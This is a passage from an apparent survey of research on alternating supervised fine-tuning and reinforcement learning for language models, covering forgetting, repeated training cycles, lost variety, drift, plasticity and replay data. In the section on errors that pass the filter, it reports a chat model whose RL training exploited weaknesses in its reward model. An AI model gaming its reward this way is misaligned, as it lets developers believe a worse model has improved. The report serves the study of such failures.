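Most of these studies test which method learns best. *TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also measured what its models forgot. It trained 7-billion-parameter agents on one of two simulated tasks, household chores in ALFWorld or online shopping in WebShop, and then on the other.

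In TSRL, the agent attempts each problem eight times. If every attempt fails, the update includes an SFT loss on a successful expert demonstration. If any attempt succeeds, the update is pure RL. The weight of the SFT loss falls steadily to zero over the first 100 of 150 steps. These are the success rates in percent, including two runs that added the SFT loss to every update with a fixed weight:

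| Training on the second task | Chores (old) | Shopping (new) | Shopping (old) | Chores (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 74.4 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 24.2 |
| SFT | 69.3 | 18.3 | 29.4 | 64.2 |
| GRPO | 74.2 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 70.3 | 60.2 | 58.7 | 84.3 |
| Joint loss, fixed weight 0.1 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 58.7 | 82.3 |
| Joint loss, fixed weight 0.5 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 58.2 | 82.6 |
| Iterative-SFT | 74.8 | 69.8 | 64.9 | 82.5 |
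| TSRL | 75.5 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 85.2 |

Training on a joint SFT and RL loss with a fixed weight caused about as much forgetting as running the two in separate phases, so merging them doesn't protect earlier skills by itself. Reducing the weight fivefold made no real difference. Iterative-SFT, the method from *Retaining by Doing* that generates new data before each pass, preserved the old skills without any RL.

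TSRL did best in both directions, but its advantage over GRPO was mostly in learning the new task. In a longer sequence ending with a third task, science experiments, GRPO retained the first two skills slightly better (71.7 and 68.9, compared with 71.5 and 68.3 for TSRL), while TSRL learned the third one better (31.9 against 29.3). The trigger's main benefit is therefore adding expert knowledge without the forgetting that SFT usually causes.

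The trigger works only with the declining weight. When Fu and colleagues kept the weight constant, success on ALFWorld was 63.5% with a weight of 1 and 69.8% with a weight of 0.1. Both are below the 74.4% that GRPO achieved without demonstrations. The full method reached 80.9%. Fu and colleagues didn't report how much the constant-weight variants forgot.

Their theory attributes the reduced forgetting to a smaller total size of SFT updates, measured in the directions that matter most to old tasks. Fewer updates should mean a smaller total. But the derivation gives only upper limits on forgetting, and it assumes that the rare updates on failed problems add up to less. That assumption may not hold, because SFT makes its largest updates on responses to which the model assigns low probability, and demonstrations for problems it always fails are often such responses.

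### Which comparisons are fair

Few of these experiments hold both data and computation constant:

| Study | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | One two-phase run used the same number of demonstrations as ReLIFT (8,640) | 416 GPU hours for ReLIFT, 508 for that run |
| Limozin and colleagues | Same 46,000 problems and solutions for every method | 500 RL steps for every method, with SFT extra in the two-phase run |
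| Chen and colleagues | Same 34,000 questions | Not matched; the two-stage run had a full SFT phase and longer responses |
| Fu and colleagues | Same tasks, but different use of demonstrations | No matched total reported |

Ma and colleagues' comparison looks the fairest, but it predates the discovery of the bugs. Limozin and colleagues addressed the extra computation in their two-phase run by cutting RL from 500 steps to 50. The shortened run needed less computation than the joint methods and still beat them on maths. However, they took the SRFT and HPT scores from the original papers and reran ReLIFT only once. In the vision-language study, the two-stage run lost despite its additional training, so more computation can't explain RL's lead there.

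All the interleaved methods here drew their SFT data from an expert or a separately trained model, and none used the current model's own filtered trajectories. Fu and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a version in which an agent stores its successful attempts and trains on them again if it later starts to fail the same problems. That cycle would be very short, with SFT only where a skill has visibly declined.

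## What happens when the cycle is repeated

Most of the experiments described above stop after one or two cycles. *Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took a small model through four cycles and tested it after each one, providing the clearest measurement of repetition so far. The model improved for two cycles and then lost almost everything it had gained. Other developers have run at least as many rounds without such a collapse, but they gave their models new tasks each time, and some left out SFT.

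### Four cycles on one small model

The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters. All the training problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems in words, with 7,473 in its training set. The loop had four steps:

1. **SFT.** The model trained on solutions by a stronger model, Qwen-Plus. For problems that the small model solved less than a quarter of the time, Qwen-Plus also rewrote the solutions, filling in missing steps and cutting unimportant ones.
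2. **Sorting.** The fine-tuned model attempted each problem eight times.
3. **RL.** GRPO trained the model on the problems it had solved at least once.
4. **Recycling.** For each remaining problem, Qwen-Plus examined one failed attempt and found the first mistake. It then supplied an explanation of the mistake, the correct next step and a short full solution. These became extra SFT examples alongside the original ones.

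The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| | GSM8K-Platinum | MAWPS | SVAMP | MATH-500 | LogiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.7 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 27.8 | 14.4 | 39.4 |
| 1 iteration | 50.4 | 60.6 | 59.3 | 31.8 | 24.3 | 45.3 |
| 2 iterations | 54.5 | 63.9 | 64.0 | 33.6 | 32.4 | 49.7 |
| 3 iterations | 44.1 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 26.2 | 25.4 | 42.7 |
| 4 iterations | 41.9 | 55.6 | 57.3 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 39.8 |

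GSM8K-Platinum is a corrected version of the GSM8K test, so it is the closest test to the training data. The score on it fell by 12.7 points, or about 150 of 1,209 questions, between the second and fourth iterations, which is far more than chance variation in the test could produce. The final score is also 3.9 points below the starting score, but that difference is borderline, at about 1.9 standard errors.

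The average ends slightly above its starting point only because of LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Its questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The original model scored 14.4%, which suggests that the marking program could not read many of its answers. Much of the later gain may therefore come from better formatting. On the four maths tests alone, the average rose from 45.6 to 54.0, then fell to 44.3.

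In the first iteration, SFT raised the five-test average from 39.4 to 42.9, RL raised it to 44.2, and recycling raised it to 45.3. There is no step-by-step breakdown for the third iteration, when the score collapsed, so either phase could have caused the collapse. He and colleagues suggest that repeated recycling added noise or made the model too specialised, but they did not test either explanation.

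The result is a reason for caution about repeating the cycle, but the experiment has several limitations. It used one very small model and one training set, and the four-iteration experiment was run only once, so it is unclear how much the outcome varies. More importantly, the SFT data came from a stronger teacher and concentrated on the model's failures, whereas the usual cycle trains mostly on the model's own successes. The collapse may therefore come from repeated off-policy SFT rather than from the alternation itself. Two further runs would help separate these causes: one that replaces the teacher's solutions with the model's own correct ones, and one that uses the same total amount of SFT and RL without alternating them.

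### Runs that kept improving

*Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two AgenticQwen models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, that were trained to use software tools. Both improved in every round of training. After each round, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, made the tasks harder. It turned maths problems that the small model had failed into new variants, and kept a variant only if it reached the same answer three times.

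For tool use, it added branches to simple workflows. A flight-booking task might change so that the flight was sold out and the agent had to look for a train. Simulated users could also try to mislead the agent, for example by claiming a refund that their membership did not entitle them to.

Scores rose steadily from round 0 to round 3. Over the whole process, the smaller model's average on two tool-use benchmarks rose from 23.8 to 47.4, and the larger model's from 36.2 to 50.2, compared with 52.0 for Qwen3-235B. Lyu and colleagues stopped after round 3 because they expected diminishing returns as their models approached the level of the model that wrote the tasks.

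These rounds used only RL, so they can't show whether SFT would have preserved the gains. All the tests involved tool use or search, so they don't show what happened to other skills. The results do show that repeated RL can keep improving a small model for at least three rounds when the tasks keep changing.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer series from Meta, with 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training begins with SFT on Llama 3.1 70B, using data that include general examples from Llama's own post-training and a fresh set of highly rated responses to recent conversations. Next comes a short phase of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and then RL. Rebuilding the response set for every version keeps it close to what the current model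 would write.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both the number of people using the characters and how much they used them. The largest gain in the amount of use was 19.4%. Some of the gains came from features Meta added, not from repeated training. Image generation on request, for instance, raised the number of active users by 1.7% when tested separately. Engagement is also a narrow target, since people may spend more time with a model that is no more accurate or helpful.

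General skills declined, but apparently not steadily. The seventh version scored below Llama 3.1 70B on every general benchmark used to test both, with the largest losses on hard maths (50.5 against 68.0) and a programming test (66.6 against 86.0). Most of the loss seems to have come early, because most of these scores held steady or rose between the second and seventh versions, although the programming score fell. Nie and colleagues don't give the same comparison for the eight versions after launch, so it is unclear whether general skills held up through all 15.

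### Alternating RL and supervised learning on a robot

The closest match to a cycle that adds new skills while keeping old ones comes from robotics. *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called iRe-VLA. The model combined a 3-billion-parameter network that interprets images and instructions with a small "action head" that controls a robot arm. It first learned 25 simulated tasks from demonstrations and was then trained on five new tasks, one at a time.

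For each new task, RL trained only the action head and left the large network frozen. The researchers collected the successful attempts and then trained both parts by supervised learning on the original demonstrations and the successes from every cycle so far. UI-TARS-2's SFT data accumulate in a similar way. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Training | 25 original tasks | 5 new tasks, average | 10 untrained tasks |
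|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 83 | 41 | 51 |
| PPO, with demonstrations replayed after each task | 69 | 35 | 39 |
| iRe-VLA | 83 | 89 | 80 |

Both RL methods replayed the old demonstrations, so replay alone can't explain why only one preserved the original skills. Protecting the large network from unstable RL updates probably mattered. But freezing the network in both phases gave worse results, so it also needed training at some point. The supervised phase let it learn what the action head had learned during RL.

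According to the iRe-VLA paper, the method improves variations on familiar skills but can't teach entirely new ones from rare rewards. Language models have no separate action head, so engineers can't directly copy how iRe-VLA divides training between the head and the full model. They could train a small add-on by RL, then use SFT to train the full model on the add-on's successful outputs, though the paper doesn't show how well this would work for language.

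### Loops from before 2025

Two earlier studies found limits to repetition in simpler loops that had no full RL phase. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested a method called ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each maths problem or 64 to each programming problem, kept up to ten correct ones, fine-tuned the base model on them, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next dataset.

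Maths accuracy rose over three iterations, although most of the gain came in the first. Programming accuracy peaked after the first iteration and fell in the second. The programming set had only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as the maths set. Repeating the cycle still helped somewhat in maths, where three iterations gave 41.9% accuracy and one iteration with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%.

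*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) compared repeated SFT, repeated DPO and alternating between the two on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each iteration started from the model produced by the previous one. Accuracy on single responses generally rose at first, then levelled off or dipped after four or five iterations.

Repeated training mostly made the model answer correctly more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. Wu and colleagues gave the first fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had failed and a later version had solved. It solved nearly all of them.

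The later studies add a full RL phase or many more versions, and together the runs suggest that fresh tasks matter:

| Run | Training in each round | Tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | SFT and RL | Same problems | Peak after 2 rounds, near the start after 4 |
| Singh and colleagues, programming | Sampling and SFT | Same problems | Peak after 1 round |
| Singh and colleagues, maths | Sampling and SFT | Same problems | Small gains up to round 3 |
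| Wu and colleagues | SFT, DPO or both in turn | Same problems | Level or falling after 4–5 rounds |
| Lyu and colleagues | RL | New, harder tasks | Gains up to round 3 |
| Nie and colleagues | SFT, DPO and RL | New conversations | 7 of 8 public versions improved |
| iRe-VLA | RL and supervised learning | One new task per round | Old skills kept, new ones learned |

These runs differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. The runs with fresh tasks also used larger models, different training methods, or people to correct problems between versions. But there is some more direct evidence. Lyu and colleagues found that adding more synthetic tasks of the same kind brought little improvement. Meta's engineers used RL to train copies of one checkpoint on prompts from either recent or older conversations. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more use among active users.

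### Lost variety

Training on a few samples per prompt can remove a valid method by chance, as in the earlier example of proofs A and B. Repetition compounds the loss. Let $H$ be the chance that two correct responses to a prompt use different methods. If engineers keep $n$ correct responses and the model learns to reproduce that set exactly, two responses drawn from the new model copy the same saved example with probability $1/n$. After $t$ cycles, the expected variety is therefore

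$$H_t = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t.$$

If method A makes up 75% of correct responses to a prompt and method B makes up 25%, two correct responses sampled independently have a 37.5% chance of using different methods ($H_0$). With four saved responses per prompt, this chance falls on average to 28% after one cycle and 12% after four. With 16 saved responses, it is still 29% after four cycles. B's average share over many prompts stays at 25%, but more and more prompts have only one method left. Counting methods over the whole dataset would miss this, so it is better to count them for each prompt.

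In practice, SFT doesn't fit its data exactly, and what a model learns on one prompt carries over to others. Both should slow the loss of less common methods. RL can speed up that loss by favouring the method that was already most common.

Wu and colleagues sampled 50 responses per problem from Mistral-7B after each iteration and found that the solutions became less varied in wording, meaning and equations, whether or not the answers were correct. After training on GSM8K, repeated SFT and alternating SFT with DPO also reduced accuracy on algebra problems from another test. Repeated DPO raised it, but mainly on the easier problems.

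Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may have caused the poorer transfer, but both changed over the same iterations, and no experiment restored variety to test this. Less varied responses don't always mean that a model can solve fewer problems. Singh and colleagues found that their fine-tuned PaLM 2 model had a higher pass@k than the base model at every $k$ they tested. Tracking pass@k on the same difficult problems after each cycle would show whether the lost variety mattered.

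### Errors that pass the filter

A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a filter that checks only the answer will keep it. Suppose a model solves a problem validly 50% of the time, reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning 5% of the time, and fails the other 45%. After filtering, 91% of the remaining solutions are valid and 9% are faulty. If the next model fits these data exactly, filtering its solutions will leave the same proportions, so filtering alone neither removes the faulty solutions nor increases their share when the cycle is repeated.

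Harder problems can raise the share of faulty solutions in the retained data. If valid solutions become as rare as faulty ones that pass, at 5% each, half the retained data will be faulty. This is a risk of making tasks harder in every cycle, especially when answers are short and easy to guess. Engineers can have people or another model check a sample of the passing solutions to estimate whether the share with faulty reasoning is rising. None of the multi-cycle studies here tracked that share.

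In preliminary tests of their training loop, Singh and colleagues had the model justify known answers, as in *STaR*. This produced many more solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning, so they dropped the technique.

Meta had a related problem with learned rewards. On real users' conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, more than the 50–65% typical of successful versions. On internal conversations, the new version won only 43.7% of the time, and use among active users fell by 2.9%. The engineers concluded that RL had exploited weaknesses in the reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large difference between the win rates on the two sets of conversations, as a warning.

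Habits can also build up through the prompts. Emoji use rose sharply in the eleventh and twelfth versions, and Meta later reduced it by changing the training data and the instructions to annotators. To look for a cause, the engineers removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 RL steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations. When previous versions wrote those turns, a new model can pick up a habit from them even if its training starts from weights without that habit.

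### Overtraining on the same prompts

When a model sees the same problems in every cycle, it can learn their particular solutions instead of a skill that carries over to others. This overfitting appears as a growing gap between accuracy on the training problems and on similar unseen ones. Singh and colleagues found that training accuracy kept rising by about the same amount with each iteration, while test accuracy improved little in maths after the first iteration and fell in programming. They suspect that overfitting was worse in programming because there were fewer problems. The results fit this explanation, but testing it would require varying the amount of data within one subject.

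He and colleagues' model also saw the same problems in each of its four iterations, so overtraining is an obvious possible explanation there too. But the reward on training problems began to decline in the later iterations, whereas simple overfitting should have kept it high. The decline may partly reflect a change in the training set, because recycling made more of the hard problems solvable and so eligible for RL. A harder mix would lower the average reward even if the model hadn't got worse. Scoring a fixed set of training problems after every iteration would show whether it had.

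### Drift from the base model

When each cycle continues from the latest checkpoint, changes to the weights can add up. A sign of this drift is that the forward KL from the base model, measured on a fixed set of prompts, grows from cycle to cycle. If scores on untrained tasks also fall, the drift is doing harm.

Singh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that accumulated drift matters. They compared two versions of their programming loop, one that fine-tuned the base model afresh in each iteration and one that continued from the previous iteration's model. The two did about equally well on the benchmark they trained for, but restarting from the base model gave much better results on HumanEval, a separate programming test. This is close to the controlled comparison missing from the published RL pipelines. However, the loop had no RL phase and the gain was in transfer to a related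 test, so the result may not hold for full cycles.

Restarting doesn't remove every kind of drift. If each dataset comes from the previous model, the data can still carry changes in style and method from one cycle to the next. The emoji example shows another way drift can carry over.

A model can keep its broad skills through additional training stages, and the choice of method can matter more than the number of stages. *ACLArena*, a 2026 study of agents trained in several stages, found that sequential training kept performance strong across several domains. By contrast, SDFT, a self-distillation method, raised the score on multi-step search from 25.0 to 38.0 but cut instruction following from 84.8 to 53.6.

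### Loss of plasticity

Repeated training might also leave a model less able to learn from the next RL phase, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, because a model can keep all its skills and still respond poorly to new training.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, studied it in a 4-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned the model on maths solutions for either 2 or 32 passes, then ran RL from both checkpoints. Before RL, the two looked almost equally good on single responses:

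| SFT | Training loss | Token entropy | MATH-500, pass@1 | Extra problems solved with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2 | 15.3 points |
| 32 passes | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8 | 11.2 points |

The heavily trained model then gained much less from RL. Its gradients were larger, but its weights changed less and its reward improved less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overconfident predictions and to a "sharp" region of weights, where small changes have large effects. The result is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that SFT scores can be misleading. They also cite a warning in Meta's Llama 4 report that "over-SFT may constrain subsequent RL".

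Liu and colleagues also found a way to restore much of the lost plasticity. They first averaged the overtrained weights with those of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ halves every change that SFT made. The neurons that contributed most to the overconfident predictions were then reset to their base values. RL worked better when it started from the repaired model, and the final model did better on unfamiliar tasks than one that had started RL after only two passes of SFT.

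The experiment covers only one transition from SFT to RL, so applying its results to repeated cycles is conjecture. At two or three passes per cycle, a model that never restarted would take 11 to 16 cycles to reach 32 passes. The data would also change between cycles, with RL in between, which could reduce the problem or make it worse. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not established whether GPT-style models lose plasticity when they learn many tasks in sequence from realistic text.

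If repeated cycles reduce a model's ability to learn, the first sign would be smaller gains from each successive RL phase, along with low entropy and large gradients that barely move the weights. Smaller gains alone are weak evidence, because a model that already solves most of its problems has less left to learn. Engineers could check by training the current model and the original one on the same new task with the same amount of RL. If the original model learns faster from a similar starting score, the cycles have probably reduced the current model's ability to learn.

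## Mixing general instruction data into each phase

A common way to limit these losses is to keep training on old skills while the model learns new ones. Engineers add general data to the SFT mixture, such as everyday requests, writing tasks or ordinary web text, as they did for DeepSeek-R1 and UI-TARS-2. Some also add general prompts to the RL phase. Most experiments on how much general data to add and where to get it use small models and new data from outside sources, so they cover only part of what happens when RL and SFT alternate.

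### How a small share can protect old skills

If general data make up a share $p$ of the mixture, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}.$$

The loss on new data doesn't penalize damage to an old skill, so training on new data alone will make a change to the weights that helps the new task slightly even if it ruins the old one. In a mixture, the same change raises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$, whose gradient then pushes the weights back. This push is weak at first, when the model still fits the old data, and grows as the model drifts.

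Consider a single weight $\theta$ that is best at 0 for the old task and at 1 for the new one, with losses $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$ and $\tfrac12 b(\theta-1)^2$. Training on the mixture settles at

$$\theta^* = \frac{(1-p)\,b}{(1-p)\,b + p\,a}.$$

With 1% general data, the weight settles at 0.99 if the two losses are equally sensitive to it ($a = b$), and at 0.09 if the new loss is a thousand times less sensitive than the other. Without general data, it would eventually reach 1 in both cases. A small share of general data therefore protects old skills mainly where changing the weights would improve the new task only slightly. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also describes replay as moving the point to which training converges.

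Mixing can't prevent forgetting when a model lacks the capacity for both the old and new data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens of text per parameter, which nearly filled its capacity. It could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with replay. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter had room for both languages.

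### One percent of pretraining text

The best-known estimate of how much is enough comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each. The share of pretraining text was 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5%, which made 1,500 runs in all. Their measure of forgetting was the rise in the loss on pretraining text, and this formula predicted the loss after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

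$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{after}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{before}} + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of new tokens available, and the other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. In this formula, adding general data has the same effect as making the model larger. For scientific papers $B$ is 544, so a 1% share of general data reduces forgetting as much as multiplying the number of parameters by 6.4.

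Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting. Their own constants give a more varied picture. The table shows how much of the middle term each share removes:

| New text | 0.1% pretraining text | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Code from GitHub | 43% | 82% | 93% |
| Scientific papers | 27% | 75% | 92% |
| Wikipedia | 13% | 51% | 76% |

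Mixing helps most with text that differs most from the pretraining data, which also causes the most forgetting without a mixture. The remaining constant $E$, about 0.05, doesn't depend on the share. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with.

A very small amount of old text can be enough. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens when its loss on the new domain reached its minimum. But the text has to be varied. When a long run repeated a small pool of old text many times, the model overfitted to the pool and forgot more. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* likewise reports less forgetting when replay data of the same size cover a wider range of facts.

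Applying the 1% figure to post-training would be risky. None of these models had learned to follow instructions or decline requests, and a low loss on web text doesn't show that a model can still do either.

### Studies that use larger shares

Later work with instruction data and reasoning tasks tends to favour more than 1% old data. *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization* (2026) varies the ratio of new to old examples from 0.25 to 4. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was highest at a ratio of 2 (one-third old data) and lower at a ratio of 4 (one-fifth old data). This held for both a fixed mixture and the paper's method, which adjusts training according to the model's entropy.

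Replaying old data can help a model learn a new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then on 4 million tokens from a new domain, keeping the total number of steps constant. Mixing the best share of web text into the second stage helped as much as having 1.09 times as much new data for code and 1.87 times as much for instruction following. They suggest that replay reduces overfitting to the small dataset and smooths an unstable period in the first few steps.

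The effect also appeared when Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on demonstrations of web navigation. Adding general chat data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. The benefit was smaller when the model had already seen the new kind of data in pretraining. In a cycle, the RL model's trajectories are already familiar to the model being fine-tuned, so general data may help the new skill less. Kotha and Liang measured performance only on the new tasks, so the shares of general data that worked best aren't necessarily the ones that best protect old skills.

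### Counting the share in tokens

Bethune and colleagues used sequences of equal length, so 1% of sequences was also 1% of tokens. Post-training examples vary much more, as in DeepSeek-R1's dataset. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an open account of how Amazon's researchers post-trained a model with 106 billion parameters, list both shares for an SFT mixture of 9 million examples:

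| Category | Share of examples | Share of training tokens | Average training tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent tasks | 39.6% | 14.2% | 1,080 |
| General chat | 17.7% | 12.2% | 2,060 |
| Maths | 12.7% | 29.4% | 6,950 |
| Coding agent tasks | 6.1% | 19.7% | 9,690 |

Most of the examples in this mixture are general tool use, but maths has twice the weight when measured in tokens. The mixture was for a first SFT phase on a pretrained model, so it wasn't replay, but the same arithmetic applies when engineers add general data to RL trajectories. If general answers average 1,000 tokens and trajectories 10,000, general data must make up 71% of the examples to reach 20% of the tokens.

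Even a count of all tokens can be misleading, because the loss usually covers only the model's own output. Chang and colleagues excluded user messages and tool output from the loss, which left 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens.

The share of examples shows how much general data counts in training only if the loss is averaged within each response first, so that short and long responses count equally. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) used this kind of average with equal numbers of new and general examples, and gave the general loss a weight of 0.25. General data therefore had 20% of the total weight, although they made up about 90% of the response tokens or more. Using the same one-to-one mixture in software that weights all tokens equally would give general data a much larger share of the weight.

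### Where the general data come from

Engineers have three main sources of general data: the data from the model's original post-training, pretraining text, and new answers that the unmodified model generates for general prompts. Few companies publish the first two, so the third is often the only one available to outsiders.

Shi and colleagues compared several sources on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They taught each model new facts from technical documents or biomedical articles, using 9,600 short question–answer pairs, and added 9,600 general examples. Forgetting is the average decline on five benchmarks, which cover instruction following, general knowledge, maths, reasoning and code:

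| General data | Loss on the general data | Forgetting (points) | Gain on new facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Text the model writes without a prompt | Match the original model's probabilities | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| General prompts, answers from a public dataset | Ordinary SFT | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| General prompts, the original model's answers | Ordinary SFT | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| General prompts, the original model's answers | Match the original model's probabilities | 2.4 | 15.5 |

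The third and fourth rows use the same prompts and the same loss, so the difference comes from who wrote the answers. The dataset's answers particularly harmed SmolLM3, whose score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 18.2 points in one domain and 12.3 in the other. Matching all the original model's token probabilities (minimising the forward KL from that model) did little better than training on its written answers.

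Much of the change that replay prevented here was in style. The new answers averaged about 30 tokens, and training only on them cut the models' median response to instruction-following prompts from 190 words to 20. On a set of reasoning tasks, the share of answers that the marking program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. A cycle usually trains on long trajectories, so it would push responses to be longer instead, and the best source of replay data for that case remains untested. The general prompts also resembled the benchmarks. Shi and colleagues point out that abilities absent from the replay data, such as safe behaviour or work with long documents, might not survive.

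Marek and colleagues got better results with pretraining text when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Since Meta hasn't released Llama's pretraining data, they tried text from another model's pretraining set and text that Llama wrote without a prompt. When they penalised changes in Llama's predictions on either kind of text, forgetting almost disappeared. But ordinary next-token training on the other model's text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because Llama had to learn a second unfamiliar distribution.

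Unprompted text may have done much better in Marek and colleagues' study than in Shi and colleagues' because the two studies tested forgetting differently. Marek and colleagues used three tests of science, common sense and general knowledge, whereas Shi and colleagues also required long answers that followed instructions. Text written outside the chat format can preserve a model's knowledge without preserving its behavior as an assistant. With such text, instruction-following scores still fell by 14 points on average.

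### Jupiter-N's replay mixture

Direct replay of original post-training data is possible when a developer has published them, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes fine-tuning it to speak Welsh, know British customs and operate a computer terminal. Three of the nine datasets were there to prevent forgetting:

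| Replay data | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron's original instruction-following data | 15,000 | 52.0 million |
| Nemotron's new answers to chat prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 million |
| Nemotron's long reasoning traces | 2,060 | 3.3 million |

Together they make up 22% of the examples but only 9.6% of the listed tokens, because 30,000 terminal trajectories account for 84% of the tokens. Replay's share of the tokens actually used in training is less certain, because the sequence length was 2,048 tokens, about a tenth of the average terminal trajectory. If the software cut off the rest, replay's share would be nearer 30%.

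The model's score on a terminal benchmark rose from 43.6 to 52.7, while its GSM8K score barely changed (93.6 to 94.0). Instruction following improved slightly. There was no run without replay at this size, so these scores don't show that replay prevented forgetting. Training also used LoRA, a low learning rate and a single pass over the data, all of which limit how much a model changes.

Trial runs on a smaller Nemotron with 4 billion parameters come closer to an ablation:

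| Model | Instruction following (IFEval) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuned without the model's own answers | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| Fine-tuned with them | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Replay recovered most of the loss in instruction following and none of the loss in maths. The replayed prompts were chat and instructions, which fits the idea that replay mainly protects the skills it covers. In another series of runs, with reasoning switched off, instruction following dropped from 80.0 to 76.9 when Welsh conversations were added to a mixture that already contained replay. Drayson changed the learning rate and other settings between runs and warns against treating the runs as a controlled comparison.

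### Mixing during the RL phase

General data in an RL phase raise a different problem, because many general tasks have no reliable reward. One solution is to add an ordinary language-modelling loss to the RL objective. This goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), an early model trained by RL on human preferences. In simplified form, its objective was

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right].$$

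The last term rewards the model for predicting pretraining text $z$, with a weight of $\gamma$. It extends training to text unrelated to the RL prompts, which the KL penalty doesn't cover because it applies only to responses to those prompts.

If a general task has a reward, engineers can add its prompts to the RL phase. The model writes its own responses, so there are no stored answers to go out of date. Under GRPO, a prompt that the model always solves has no effect until drift makes some of its responses fail. Training on that prompt then helps restore the skill. RL on mixed prompts thus corrects damage after it appears, but it can't restore a skill that has fallen to zero.

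In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches together in models that read images and text. They first found that published reasoning models were generally worse than the models they were built from at perception and at handling distorted images. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 500 steps on reasoning problems alone. Its score on LISA, a test of finding the part of an image that a phrase describes, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. It also got slightly worse at reading text in images, but its scores on the other seven tests rose.

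The RECAP method mixes in two kinds of general data. In the first, the model draws a box around a described object and is rewarded for overlap with the correct box. The second consists of questions about text in images, which the model learns from through an SFT loss, with no reward. Training therefore has several objectives, including correct reasoning and correct format, and RECAP adjusts their weights during the run.

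For each objective $k$, it compares the average loss over the last ten steps, $\mu_k$, with the average over the ten before, $\tilde\mu_k$. It also measures how much the loss fluctuates, $\sigma_k$. The weight of each of the $K$ objectives is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k} + \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}, \qquad T = 5.$$

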